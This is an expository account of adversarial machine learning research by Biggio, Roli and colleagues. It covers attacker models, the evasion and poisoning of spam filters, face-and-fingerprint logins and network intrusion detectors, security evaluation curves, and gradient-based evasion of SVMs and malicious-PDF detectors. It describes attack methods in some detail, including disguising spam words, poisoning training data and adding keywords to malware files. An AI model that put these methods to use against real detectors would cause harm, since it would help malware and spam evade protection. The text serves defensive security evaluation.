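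D_c⋆ ∈ arg max A(D_c′, θ), where D_c′ ranges over Φ(D_c)

D_c is the set of samples that the attacker starts with, such as her original spam emails. Φ(D_c) contains every altered version of the set that her capability permits, and D_c′ is one of those versions. The objective function A scores each version by how well it serves her goal, given her knowledge, θ. "Arg max" selects the versions with the highest score, and she sends one of these, D_c⋆.

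In the spam filter example from the first section, the weights are +2 for "viagra", +1 for "free" and −1.5 each for "meeting" and "regards", with a bias of −0.5. An email containing the first two words scores 2.5. The attacker has perfect knowledge, Φ contains every email that differs from hers in at most n_max words, and A is −g(x′). With one change, her best move is to disguise "viagra", which lowers the score to 0.5 and leaves the email blocked. With two, she also adds "meeting", which lowers the score to −1 and gets the email through. Adding "meeting" and "regards" instead would lower the score only to −0.5.

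Biggio and colleagues find the best attack on any linear filter with features of this kind in the same way. They take the words in decreasing order of absolute weight, disguise those that count as spam, add those that count as legitimate, and stop after n_max changes. An attacker with limited knowledge would do the same with the weights of her surrogate.

Poisoning fits the formula too, but it takes more computation. The attacker's objective becomes

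A(D_c′, θ) = L(D_val, w⋆)

where D_val is a set of clean samples that she keeps for checking, and L is the loss, a measure of the classifier's errors on them. The parameters w⋆ come from training the classifier on ordinary data together with her poisoned samples D_c′. One optimisation problem therefore sits inside another. To find out how good a set of poisoned samples is, she has to train a classifier on it. For an error-specific attack, she replaces the true labels in D_val with the wrong ones she wants and minimises the loss instead.

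### An impostor at a face-and-fingerprint login

Biggio and colleagues applied the whole model to a login that checks both a face and a fingerprint. Each authorised user, or client, first leaves a template of both. Anyone who later claims to be that client presents a face and a finger, and two matching programs compare them with the templates. Each returns a similarity score, so the classifier's input is only two numbers, x = (x_fing, x_face). It accepts the person if

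p(x | genuine) / p(x | impostor) ≥ t

that is, if the two scores are sufficiently more likely to come from a genuine user than from an impostor. Designers commonly believed that such a system was safer than one with a single trait, since an impostor would have to fake both.

The impostor wants to pass as one particular client, which is a targeted integrity violation, and she tries to get the highest matching score she can. She knows who the client is and which traits the system uses, but not the decision rule or its parameters, and she gets no feedback. She controls only her own login attempts, not the training data or the proportion of impostors. She can fake one trait, and the designer runs the test once with a fake fingerprint and once with a fake face.

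The designer still has to decide how good the fake is. Making and testing real fakes is laborious, so the researchers assumed a perfect one, which gets the same score as the client's own finger or face. They could then simulate an attack by replacing the impostor's score for that trait with the client's. Suppose an impostor scores 0.1 for her finger and 0.2 for her face, while the client scores 0.9 and 0.8. The fingerprint attack changes the impostor's scores to (0.9, 0.2), and the face attack changes them to (0.1, 0.8). The researchers concede that assuming perfect fakes may be too pessimistic.

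The impostor has little left to optimise here and needs no surrogate. Judged by her knowledge alone, she is a weak attacker, but having a perfect replica of someone's fingerprint makes her a strong one. Reporting only her knowledge setting would mislead readers about how severe the test was.

Different assumptions about a similar system lead to a different attack. Some face-recognition systems keep a client's template up to date by averaging in new images that match it closely. Roli and colleagues describe an attacker who submits a series of printed faces, each close enough to the current template for the system to absorb it, until she can log in as the victim with her own face. Her capability now includes control over part of the training data, and her goal is to succeed with as few fakes as possible. She knows the victim's template if she has perfect knowledge, but with limited knowledge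 she has to start from a photograph similar to it, perhaps from a social network, and in the researchers' example this took more attempts.

### How the model changed between 2013 and 2018

The 2013 evasion paper used only the parts of the model it needed, covering two classes, changes to test data alone, and an attacker with perfect or limited knowledge. The 2014 framework paper also covered changes to training data, and it added class proportions and the number of samples. Both papers listed feedback from the classifier as a kind of knowledge. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) wrote that the attacker can use feedback to search directly for an input that gets past the classifier, or train a surrogate on the classifier's answers. They added that an attacker with perfect knowledge does not need feedback.

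The group dropped feedback from the list in 2017, when it adopted the symbol θ. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware, used three components, (D, X, f). Muñoz-González and colleagues used four. In their surrogate-learner setting, the attacker knew the training data, perhaps because it was public, and lacked only the algorithm. By 2018 the attacker in the setting with the same name knew neither, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

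There is a case for leaving feedback out, because the other four components describe how the designer built the classifier, while feedback is a way of learning about them. Biggio and Roli still mention it as something that attackers with limited knowledge may have. But without feedback in θ, two attackers can have the same θ even if one can query the classifier thousands of times and the other cannot query it at all. Papernot and colleagues had distinguished between an "oracle" attacker, who chooses inputs and sees the outputs, and a weaker one, who only collects input-output pairs that she did not choose.

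Suya and colleagues, who surveyed 164 attacks, went further, classifying attackers by whether they can submit queries, how much each answer reveals, and how good and plentiful their own data are. An answer may contain only a label, the confidence scores of the top few classes, or all the scores. Such details can change the outcome of a comparison between attacks. When the researchers added surrogate models to one apparently weak attack, a newer paper's claim to have outperformed it no longer held.

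### Whether to assume that the attacker knows everything

The Cagliari group uses perfect knowledge as the reference setting because it gives a lower bound on the classifier's performance, but does not present it as typical. Biggio and colleagues call it "potentially too pessimistic" in their chapter on SVMs, and *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* states that an attacker is unlikely to learn the trained parameters.

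Testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge bounds the damage only if the designer has found the best attack. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) warns that optimising an attack directly against the trained classifier may not be effective, and that even an attacker who knows the classifier may do better with a smoother surrogate. If the designer tries only the direct attack, a less informed attacker with a surrogate could do more damage than the supposed worst case. Tests with perfect knowledge should therefore include attacks optimised against surrogates.

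The worst case may also be a poor guide to ordinary risk. The FAIL model is based on the premise that realistic attackers know the system imperfectly and have limited means. Keeping the training data secret may stop many such attackers, but a test that assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge does not measure that protection.

The framework paper did not apply the default uniformly either. Of its three attackers, only the spammer had perfect knowledge. The impostor did not know the decision rule, and an intruder who poisoned a network monitor knew only the features it used and the general kind of classifier. The researchers made up for this by making generous assumptions about capability. They assumed that the impostor could produce perfect fakes and that the intruder fully controlled the features of the samples she injected.

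Assuming that the attacker has perfect knowledge is a sound default for a designer who wants to claim that a classifier can withstand a given amount of manipulation, but a poor basis for predicting how many attackers will succeed. The framework recommends repeating the test at several levels of knowledge where necessary. A large gap between the results for perfect and limited knowledge means that the system's security depends heavily on keeping information from attackers.

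### Whether an attacker can know nothing

By 2017 several researchers had reported attacks that needed no substantial knowledge of the features, the algorithm or the training data. The attacker only submitted inputs and observed the labels or confidence scores. Biggio and Roli object to calling this "zero knowledge", because the attacker knows what the classifier is for and must have some idea of which changes will affect its features. For example, adding code that never runs won't affect a malware detector that watches what programs do when they run. If the classifier tells animals apart in images, she knows that its features are pixels and that it was trained on pictures of animals. This is why every component in the "zero knowledge" setting has a hat instead of being left blank.

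They are right that the name is inaccurate, but this hardly weakens the attacks. Biggio and Roli allow that the attacker may "get to know" which kind of features the system uses, and she could do so by querying it. She might start out knowing only the system's purpose, which is public, then try several kinds of change, see which ones affect the answer, and infer what the detector measures. She would still be attacking without substantial prior knowledge, and Biggio and Roli report the researchers as claiming no more than that.

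The objection is much stronger when the attacker cannot submit queries. If she also has no idea what the classifier measures, she can only guess. The danger posed by a "zero knowledge" attacker therefore depends mainly on feedback, the component that the 2018 notation leaves out.

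## Measuring how performance falls under simulated attack

An attacker model describes an attack but does not measure how much harm it would do. To measure that, a designer needs training and test data as they would look if the attack had happened, which cross-validation on the collected data does not provide. In their 2014 framework paper, Biggio and colleagues specify how the attack would change the distribution of the data, draw samples from the changed distribution, and measure the classifier's performance on them in the usual way.

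### How an attack changes the data

The researchers start with the usual two variables, the features X and the class Y, which is either legitimate (L) or malicious (M). They add a third variable, A, which is true (T) for a sample that the attacker has manipulated and false (F) for any other. The joint distribution is

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A)

The right-hand side describes how to produce a sample in three steps: choose its class, then whether the attacker has manipulated it, then its features. Each factor also captures part of the attacker's capability. A spammer who sends more messages changes p(Y), the proportions of the classes. The share of spam that she manipulates is p(A = T | Y = M), and p(X | Y = M, A = T) is the distribution of the manipulated spam's features.

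For samples that the attacker leaves alone, the framework keeps the stationarity assumption:

p(X | Y, A = F) = p_D(X | Y)

where p_D is the distribution of the collected data. The designer sets the factors separately for training and test data, because poisoning changes the training data and evasion changes the test data.

Within each class, the samples are then a mixture of manipulated and untouched ones:

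p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = T) p(A = T | Y) + p(X | Y, A = F) p(A = F | Y)

Suppose a filter catches 95% of untouched spam and 20% of manipulated spam, and the spammer manipulates half of her messages. The filter then catches 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5% of the total. For an evasion attack, a designer can therefore measure the detection rate on each kind of spam and calculate the rate for any mix of the two. This method does not work for poisoning, because each amount of poisoned data produces a different classifier.

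The model can also cover several kinds of manipulation at once, with a separate variable A for each. A designer who expects legitimate email to change over time can let the distribution of untouched samples depend on the date.

The hard part is p(X | Y, A = T), because no known formula describes manipulated spam. The researchers instead draw from a set of simulated attack samples. Designers can produce this set with any technique that suits their application, including those earlier researchers devised for a single kind of system.

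### Drawing the training and test sets

The designer splits the collected data into a training part and a test part. The designer keeps a part unchanged if the attack doesn't affect it, and otherwise builds a replacement with a short algorithm. The algorithm takes the number of samples n, the distributions p(Y) and p(A | Y), and a source of samples for each combination of class and A.

1. Start with an empty set S.
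2. Repeat steps 3 to 6 n times.
3. Draw a class y from p(Y).
4. Draw a value a from p(A | Y = y).
5. Draw the features x from p(X | Y = y, A = a) if there is a formula for it. Otherwise pick a stored sample of that kind at random, and leave it in the store so that it can come up again.
6. Add the pair (x, y) to S.
7. Return S.

If n = 10,000, 60% of the emails are spam and the spammer manipulates half of the spam, S will contain about 4,000 legitimate emails, 3,000 untouched spam emails and 3,000 manipulated ones. S does not include the value of a, so a manipulated spam email has the label "malicious", like any other spam.

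Some stored samples will appear in S more than once and others not at all. Biggio and colleagues expect this to cause about as much error as it does in ordinary resampling methods, which is usually small compared with the error from limited or noisy training data.

Some poisoning attacks need a different order of steps because the samples are not independent. The attacker designs each poisoned sample for the current training set, including the samples she has already added. The designer therefore draws all the values of y and a first, then fills in the untouched samples, and finally creates the poisoned ones one at a time.

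### The security evaluation curve

One run of this procedure measures the classifier's performance at one level of attack. The designer repeats it with increasingly strong attacks and plots performance against attack strength. Biggio and Roli call this plot a security evaluation curve. Its horizontal axis might show the number of words changed in an email, the total change to an image, or the share of training data that is poisoned. At zero attack strength, performance is the same as in an ordinary test.

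The vertical axis can show any measure of performance that suits the application. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) applied the procedure to handwritten digits, spam and PDF files. It plots the share of malicious samples that a classifier catches while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate ones.

A small example shows what such a curve can reveal. Two spam filters look only for the words "cheap", "pills" and "click". Filter 1 gives them weights of +2, +1.5 and +0.5, while filter 2 gives each word +1.333. Both have a bias of −1 and block any email that scores zero or more. A spam email with all three words scores 3 on both filters. The attacker knows the weights and disguises the words one at a time, which in effect deletes them, starting with the one with the largest weight.

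| Words disguised | Score on filter 1 | Score on filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | −0.5 (passes) | 0.33 |
| 3 | −1 (passes) | −1 (passes) |

To draw a curve, the designer needs more than one email. Suppose the test set has four spam emails, one with all three words and one with each possible pair. Without an attack, both filters catch all four. The share that each one catches then falls as follows:

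| Words disguised in each email | Filter 1 | Filter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary test would show no difference between the filters, but Filter 1 is easier to evade because it relies heavily on the word "cheap". Researchers have defended against such evasion by making the weights more even.

But these curves don't show how much legitimate email each filter blocks. A legitimate email whose only listed word is "click" scores −0.5 on filter 1 and 0.33 on filter 2, so only filter 2 blocks it. Biggio and colleagues avoid this problem in their spam experiment by plotting AUC10%, which compares filters at equal rates of blocked legitimate email.

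### Eight spam filters

The framework paper contains three experiments, each with a different kind of attack. Biggio and colleagues set them up as follows:

| | Spam filter | Face-and-fingerprint login | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data that the attacker changes | Test data | Test data | Training data |
| Samples that she manipulates | All test spam | All impostors' login attempts | All malicious training samples |
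| How the researchers made attack samples | Changed words in each spam email | Replaced one of the impostor's two scores with the client's | Copied the features of the test intrusions |
| Attack strength | Maximum number of words changed | One perfect fake | Share of poisoned training data, from 0 to 50% |

The spam experiment used the eight filters that did about equally well in ordinary tests. The emails came from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. The researchers took the 20,000 earliest emails and used the earlier half for training, so each filter learned only from emails older than those it had to classify.

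Four of the filters were linear SVMs, and the other four used logistic regression, which also learns a weight for each word but chooses the weights by a different criterion. For each algorithm, the researchers tried vocabularies of the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words that best distinguished spam from legitimate email.

One of the simulated spammer's two tricks, inserting words typical of legitimate email, is known as a good word attack. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* calls it one of the most common techniques spammers used. The researchers who ran the simulation applied both tricks by changing ones to zeros and zeros to ones in the rows of features, starting with the most heavily weighted features, without rewriting any emails.

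When AUC10% reached zero, after 30 to 50 changes, a filter would catch no spam even if its designer let it block a tenth of legitimate email. Before that point, logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did best at every attack strength. Vocabulary size cannot fully explain this, because the SVM with 20,000 words did worse.

The attack strength in this experiment is only a rough measure of how much an attack would harm the spammer's message, because it counts each added or disguised word as one change. The spammer can put 50 innocent words below her advertisement without making it any harder to read, but disguising 50 words in the advertisement itself might make it unreadable.

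### A login with one fake trait

The second experiment tested the login that checks both a face and a fingerprint. The researchers used similarity scores for 517 people from a public dataset from NIST, the US standards institute. For each trait, each person had one genuine score, from a comparison with their own template, and 516 impostor scores. Pairing the face and fingerprint scores gave 517 genuine pairs and 266,772 impostor pairs. The researchers estimated the score distributions from 80% of the pairs and tested the login on the rest.

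They imagined a designer who chose the threshold without considering fakes. At a reasonable setting, the login accepted 90% of genuine users and only 0.1% of impostors. Fakes did not change the rate for genuine users, but the login accepted about 10% of impostors when each had a perfect fake of the client's face, and about 70% when each had a perfect fake fingerprint.

One fake can be enough because of how the login combines the two scores. The researchers assumed, as is usual in biometrics, that the scores are independent once it is known whether the person is genuine, so the ratio that the login compares with its threshold is the product of one factor for the finger and one for the face. Suppose the threshold is 100. An impostor's own face might contribute a factor of 1/20, because such a poor match is 20 times more likely to come from an impostor than from the client. If her fake fingerprint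 contributes a factor of 10,000, the product is 500 and the login accepts her. The impostors in the training data had no fakes, and if they hardly ever matched a client's fingerprint closely, the login will treat a close match as overwhelming evidence that the person is genuine.

Biggio and colleagues' figures show that adding a second trait helps, but much less than designers commonly believed. Their own conclusion, that the combined system is no more secure than either of its parts, is slightly too strong. Since a perfect fake gets the same score as the real trait, a login that checked only fingerprints and accepted 90% of genuine users would also accept 90% of perfect fake fingerprints. The combined system accepted 70% of them, and only 10% of fake faces.

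The researchers did not draw a security evaluation curve for the login because their impostor had either a perfect fake or none. A curve would have required fakes of varying quality, and the group studied actual fakes separately.

### An intrusion detector trained on poisoned traffic

The third experiment was about poisoning. Some intrusion detectors learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm when they see anything else. Normal traffic changes, so these detectors need retraining on recent traffic, and an attacker can send some of that traffic.

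The detector in the experiment represented each packet by 256 numbers, which record how often each possible byte value occurs in its content. It used a one-class SVM, which learns from normal examples alone. The designer had to choose γ, which sets how quickly the RBF kernel's similarity falls with distance. The researchers compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 0.01.

The attacker wanted the detector to accept the intrusions she was planning. Sending them unchanged during training might have disrupted the system and led the designer to discard the data, but she could shuffle the bytes of each packet first. A shuffled packet does no damage but has the same 256 features, because it contains the same bytes. The researchers therefore copied the features of the test intrusions into the training data without building any packets.

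They had 1,699,822 legitimate packets that a web server received over five days in 2006, and 205 malicious ones from known intrusions. They trained the detector on the first 20,000 legitimate packets from day one and added more and more poisoned samples, until these made up half of the training data. They tested it on the first 20,000 legitimate packets from day two and all 205 malicious ones.

Without poisoning, the detector with γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than the one with γ = 0.01. Its performance dropped suddenly under poisoning, and with about 1% of the data poisoned it was already the worse of the two. The performance of the detector with γ = 0.01 hardly changed until more than 30% of the data was poisoned, and then it fell very slightly.

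The kernel explains the difference. For example, two packets at a distance of 3 have a similarity of exp(−0.5 × 9), or about 0.01, when γ is 0.5, and exp(−0.01 × 9), or about 0.91, when γ is 0.01. With the larger γ, each training packet affects only its immediate surroundings, so the detector models normal traffic as a set of narrow peaks, and a poisoned sample adds a peak exactly where the later intrusion will be. With the smaller γ, many normal packets together determine the score at any point, so a few poisoned samples make little difference.

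The 1% figure is less surprising given that, in a training set of this size, it corresponds to about 200 poisoned samples, or roughly one for each of the 205 intrusions. Because the algorithm may pick the same intrusion more than once, about 63% of the intrusions would have an exact copy in the training data at that level.

Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker could inject at most 1% of the training data. The choice also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose γ = 0.01 lowers AUC10% by 0.001 when there is no attack and raises it by 0.03 when there is one. Then it is better on average if the probability of an attack is above 0.001 / 0.031, or about 3%.

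### How far the results depend on the data

Biggio and colleagues name two limitations of their method. First, the evaluation is empirical, so its results depend on the data. Deriving a classifier's security mathematically instead would require a complete model of the problem and the attacker, which may be very difficult to build for a real application. Second, because the method is meant for every application, it can give only general guidance on how to simulate attacks.

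The three experiments illustrate the first limitation. The spam results come from one collection of email, split once into training and test data. The login test had only about 103 genuine pairs of scores, and every simulated fake's score came from one of those pairs. The intrusion detector was tested on 205 intrusions, so each one accounts for about half a percentage point of its detection rate.

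These samples are large enough to support the main findings because the differences were so big. A rise in false acceptance from 0.1% to 70% cannot be an accident of sampling. The samples are weaker evidence for more detailed claims, such as the ranking of the eight spam filters. A company that receives different email should repeat the experiment with its own messages before choosing logistic regression with 20,000 words.

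### Curves that cross

The curves of the two intrusion detectors cross at about 1% poisoning. A designer would choose one detector after testing without poisoning and the other after testing at 10%, though both measurements would be correct.

Researchers working on image classifiers later met the same problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed plotting robustness as a curve instead of measuring it at a single attack strength. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) looked at 22 papers from recent machine-learning conferences and found that 12 still gave results for only one strength.

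Risse and colleagues then compared published training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The table below shows the share of images that each classifier got wrong when the attacker could change every colour value of an image by up to a fixed number of steps on a scale of 255.

| Maximum change | Adversarial training | Training with a robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 38% | 43% |
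| 4 steps | 68% | 57% |
| 8 steps | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked images, ranked first of four robust methods at an attack strength of one step and last at eight. Other researchers had used strengths throughout this range, so a paper could have reported either ranking without doing anything unusual.

Testing at a few attack strengths instead of one does not fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two separate sets of strengths, there exist data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every strength in the first set and worse at every strength in the second.

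The ranking also depends on how the designer measures change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), including Biggio, Fumera and Roli, compared 20 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Frontiers*. When they limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, 17 of the 20 moved at least five places in the ranking as the limit changed. They also ranked the classifiers by the area under the whole curve, which removes the need to choose a limit. But the classifier that came first when they limited how much any single colour value could change was in the bottom half under each of three other measures of change.

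Scionis and colleagues point out that the area under a curve also has a drawback, because it does not show whether a classifier is strong against small changes or large ones. A designer choosing between two classifiers whose curves cross needs to know which part of the curves matters. For a spam filter, it is the part where people can still read the advertisement. For an intrusion detector, it is the part up to the largest share of traffic that an attacker could realistically send.

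### Curves that are too high

A security evaluation curve shows how a classifier performs against the attack that the designer simulated. If a better attack exists, the curve is too high. The spam experiment's curves are exact for the filters and emails it used, because its attack is the best possible one against linear filters. The poisoning experiment's curves may be too high, because the researchers chose to copy the intrusions' features, which seemed intuitively best, but did not prove that this was the best attack.

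Scionis and colleagues describe the problem precisely for evasion. Let d(x) be the smallest change with which the simulated attack gets input x misclassified. The measured curve is

ρ(ε) = the share of inputs with d(x) > ε

where ε is the attack strength. The smallest change that would really work may be smaller than d(x), but it cannot be larger. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and further searching can lower it but never raise it.

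Simulating a poor attack can be misleading, as the two small spam filters show. If the attacker disguises the heaviest words first, she needs 2, 2, 1 and 1 changes to get the four emails past filter 1, and 3, 2, 2 and 2 to get them past filter 2. If she disguises the lightest words first, she needs 3, 2, 2 and 2 changes against filter 1 as well. The two curves are then identical, so the designer would wrongly conclude that the filters are equally secure.

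A low curve is stronger evidence of vulnerability than a high curve is of security. A classifier that fails under a simulated attack is vulnerable to that attack, but one that does well may be secure or may have faced a weak attack, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell which. Scionis and colleagues use this asymmetry to save computing time. They first test a new classifier with an attack that takes little computation, and reject it if its curve is already lower than an established classifier's curve under a thorough attack. Otherwise, they still need to test the new classifier with the thorough attack.

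Biggio and Roli give an example of a good result that did not last. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested their detector of malicious PDF files, a nonlinear SVM, against the most aggressive evasion attack they could devise. The attack succeeded for 0.025% of the files, and Šrndić and Laskov suggested that the classifier's nonlinearity made it robust. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack could fool linear classifiers but was too simple to fool nonlinear ones.

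## Gradient-based evasion of nonlinear classifiers

The 2013 result for the PDF detector seemed good evidence that a nonlinear classifier could resist evasion without any special defence. Šrndić and Laskov (2017) describe the detector in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, which they had presented at a conference in 2013. The detector looked only at how a PDF file organised its contents. A PDF is a tree of named objects, and a path such as /Pages/Count or /OpenAction/JS leads from its root to one item. The detector recorded which of 6,087 such paths a file contained, and an SVM with an RBF kernel then classified the file.

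The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the classifier and could add content to a malicious file but not remove any, because removal might break the malicious code. Adding the paths with the most negative weights fooled a linear SVM. The same example did not fool the RBF SVM, so the researchers tried the strongest attack they could think of. They copied all the paths from the legitimate file that the SVM classified with the most confidence into 5,000 malicious files. The number of malicious files that the detector missed rose only from 28 to 30.

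Šrndić and Laskov give the success rate as 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack reduced a linear SVM's accuracy to about 50%. They call this a 50% success rate, but half of the test files were legitimate, so 50% accuracy could mean that nearly every malicious file evaded detection.

They had no rigorous explanation for the difference. They argued that the attacker controls the paths, but the decision depends on a nonlinear transformation of them that is "mathematically hard to invert". They also suggested that the classifiers easiest to interpret are the easiest to evade, since decision trees had been trivial to evade and the RBF SVM was almost impossible to interpret.

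### Why copying a legitimate file was a weak test

Copying works on a linear classifier because the weights of the paths add up. If a malicious file's own paths contribute +4 and the copied paths contribute −6, the total is −2 and the classifier accepts the file. With an RBF kernel, the score depends on how close the combined file is to each training example. The combined file contains everything from both originals, so it may not be close to the legitimate examples.

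The researchers chose the legitimate file by its own score, which does not predict the score of the combination. They also tried only one combination for each malicious file, although an attacker could have added any selection from thousands of paths. Biggio and Roli argue that researchers should compare classifiers under the same worst-case assumptions. Here, that would have meant using the best available attack on each SVM.

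The detector had missed a large group of malicious files during a ten-week trial. Each week Šrndić and Laskov retrained it and tested it on new files from VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs. In one week it missed 37% of the malicious files, mostly because 1,842 of them had the same structure of 99 paths, which fell just on the wrong side of the boundary. The detector caught another 2,595 files that had those 99 paths and 11 more. The researchers thought that most of these files came from a single source that generated variants automatically. Retraining solved the problem, and there is no sign that anyone was targeting this detector. But the episode showed that malicious files could get past it while differing only slightly from files it caught, so a deliberate search had a good chance of finding more.

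### Following the slope of the discriminant function

Biggio and Roli recall that the 2013 result made them wonder what an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers would look like. They realised that the attacker could use the gradient of the discriminant function g. The gradient, ∇g(x), gives the rate at which g rises as each feature increases. It points in the direction in which g rises fastest from x, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers g fastest. The attacker can find this direction without inverting or interpreting the classifier's transformation.

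Earlier work on evasion had covered linear classifiers and classifiers for which one of the two classes fills a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes. Biggio and colleagues, including both designers of the PDF detector, extended this work to any classifier whose discriminant function has a gradient. They adapted a technique for kernel classifiers that Golland had published in 2002.

Their attacker starts with a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the altered sample x that solves

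minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the amount of change. Biggio and Roli call this a maximum-confidence attack, because she keeps lowering g after crossing the threshold, for as long as the limit allows. An attacker who doesn't know g minimises the discriminant function of a surrogate classifier instead.

The gradient is different for each kind of classifier:

- For a linear classifier, ∇g(x) = w, the list of weights.
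- For an SVM with an RBF kernel, ∇g(x) = −2γ Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ).
- For a neural network with one hidden layer, the rate for feature j is g(1 − g) Σₖ wₖ δₖ(1 − δₖ) vₖⱼ, where wₖ is the weight that the output unit gives to hidden unit k.

A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attacker can plan all her changes at the start. With an RBF kernel, every malicious training example pushes the sample away and every legitimate one pulls it closer. Each push or pull depends on the example's weight αᵢ and its distance from the sample, and almost disappears when the example is very far away. The gradient's direction changes as the sample moves, so the attacker has to recalculate it after every step.

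The chain rule gives the network's gradient by multiplying the rates of change from the input through the hidden units to the output. One factor is g(1 − g), where g is the network's output. This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999, so a small change to a file hardly alters the output if the network is almost certain that the file is malicious.

The attack repeats four steps:

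1. Compute the gradient at the current sample and scale it to length 1.
2. Move the sample a distance t in the opposite direction.
3. If it is now more than d_max from x⁰, project it, which means moving it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Stop if the last move hardly lowered the objective. Otherwise, return to the first step.

If d is the straight-line distance, projection shrinks all the changes by the same factor. For example, if the distance is 5 and the limit is 4, the attacker multiplies each change by 0.8. She also enforces any other restrictions, such as a ban on removing content, in this step.

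Some features, such as how often a keyword appears in a file, can only take whole numbers. For these, Biggio and colleagues change one feature at a time. They choose the permitted change with the steepest slope and skip any that would raise the objective. Some changes can raise it because the slope may not accurately predict the effect of changing a feature by a whole unit.

### A worked example

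Consider an SVM with a single feature x, an RBF kernel with γ = 1, and only two training examples that matter, a malicious one at 0 and a legitimate one at 2. If both have an importance of 1 and the bias is zero, the discriminant function is

g(x) = exp(−(x − 0)²) − exp(−(x − 2)²)

The classifier labels a sample malicious if g is zero or more, so the boundary is at x = 1, halfway between the two examples.

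The attacker starts at x = 0.5, where g is about 0.67. The slope is

−2(0.5) exp(−0.25) + 2(0.5 − 2) exp(−2.25) ≈ −0.78 − 0.32 = −1.10

It is negative, so increasing x lowers g. Both terms have the same sign because moving right takes her away from the malicious example and towards the legitimate one. With steps of 0.2, she gets these results:

| Step | x | g(x) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.67 | −1.10 |
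| 1 | 0.7 | 0.43 | −1.34 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.15 | −1.46 |
| 3 | 1.1 | −0.15 | −1.46 |

If d_max is 0.4, the third step would take the attacker 0.6 from the start, so the projection returns her to 0.9, where g is about +0.15 and the classifier still detects the sample. If d_max is 0.6, she can stay at 1.1, where g is about −0.15 and the sample evades detection. With no limit, she would continue to about x = 2.03, where g reaches its minimum of about −0.98.

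The attacker's starting point also matters. At x = −0.5 the slope is about +0.77, so the attack moves left, away from both examples. Along the way, g falls towards zero but stays positive, because every point on that side is closer to the malicious example than to the legitimate one. The attack stops in a region with no training data, and the classifier still labels the sample malicious. To reach the legitimate-looking samples on the other side, the attack would first have to increase g.

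### Pulling the attack towards legitimate samples

Biggio and colleagues dealt with this problem by adding a second term to the objective. The attacker now minimises

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

where the sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. Each sample contributes more the closer x is to it, so the sum estimates how densely legitimate samples occupy that part of the feature space. The bandwidth h sets how far a sample's influence extends, and λ sets the weight of the density term. With λ = 0, the attack is the same as before. The researchers call the term a "mimicry" component, because it favours altered samples that resemble legitimate ones.

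In the one-dimensional example, suppose the attacker knows of the legitimate sample at 2 and chooses λ = 6 and h = 2. At x = −0.5 the density term has a slope of about −0.86, which just outweighs the slope of +0.77 from g, so she now moves right. Her score first gets worse, rising from 0.78 to 0.98 at x = 0, then falls, and she crosses the boundary after a total change of 1.5. If λ were 4, the density term would be too weak and she would still move left.

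The density term also helps an attacker who relies on a surrogate. A classifier's score is largely arbitrary in regions with little training data, so the surrogate may label a sample there legitimate when the real classifier does not. The two are more likely to agree where legitimate samples are common.

The density term may increase the number of changes the attacker needs to reach the same score, because the direction of steepest descent on F is usually not the steepest on g. Biggio and colleagues point out that the term can also steer her away from places where evasion would be easy. If a classifier draws a tight boundary around known malicious samples and labels everything else legitimate, any sample sufficiently unlike them will get through, and making it look legitimate wastes changes. With a strict limit on changes, the attack may then fail. A designer who simulates the attack should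 therefore run it both with and without the term.

### Turning a 3 into a 7

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the method on MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 features. The classifier had to distinguish 3s, treated as the malicious class, from 7s. It was a linear SVM trained on 100 images, and the attacker had perfect knowledge of it.

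The attacker could change the grey levels of an image by a total of 5,000, an average of about six per pixel on a scale of 255. She made these changes in up to 500 steps of 10 each. Without the density term, the score fell quickly, and the classifier classified the altered 3 as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. The density term was unnecessary here because the simpler attack succeeded, but the images show its effect clearly.

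This demonstration used a linear classifier, although Biggio and Roli later described it as the first adversarial examples on MNIST against nonlinear algorithms. All of the paper's evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from its experiment with PDF files.

### Adding keywords to malicious PDF files

The PDF experiment used 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public collection of malware, and 500 legitimate files from the web. Biggio and colleagues randomly split them into 500 training files and 500 test files, did this five times, and averaged the results. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that label the objects in a file, and they capped each count at 100.

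The attacker could again only add content, which is easy because the PDF format lets a user append a new version to an existing file. The constraint is therefore x ≥ x⁰ for every feature, and d_max is the total number of keywords added, from 0 to 50.

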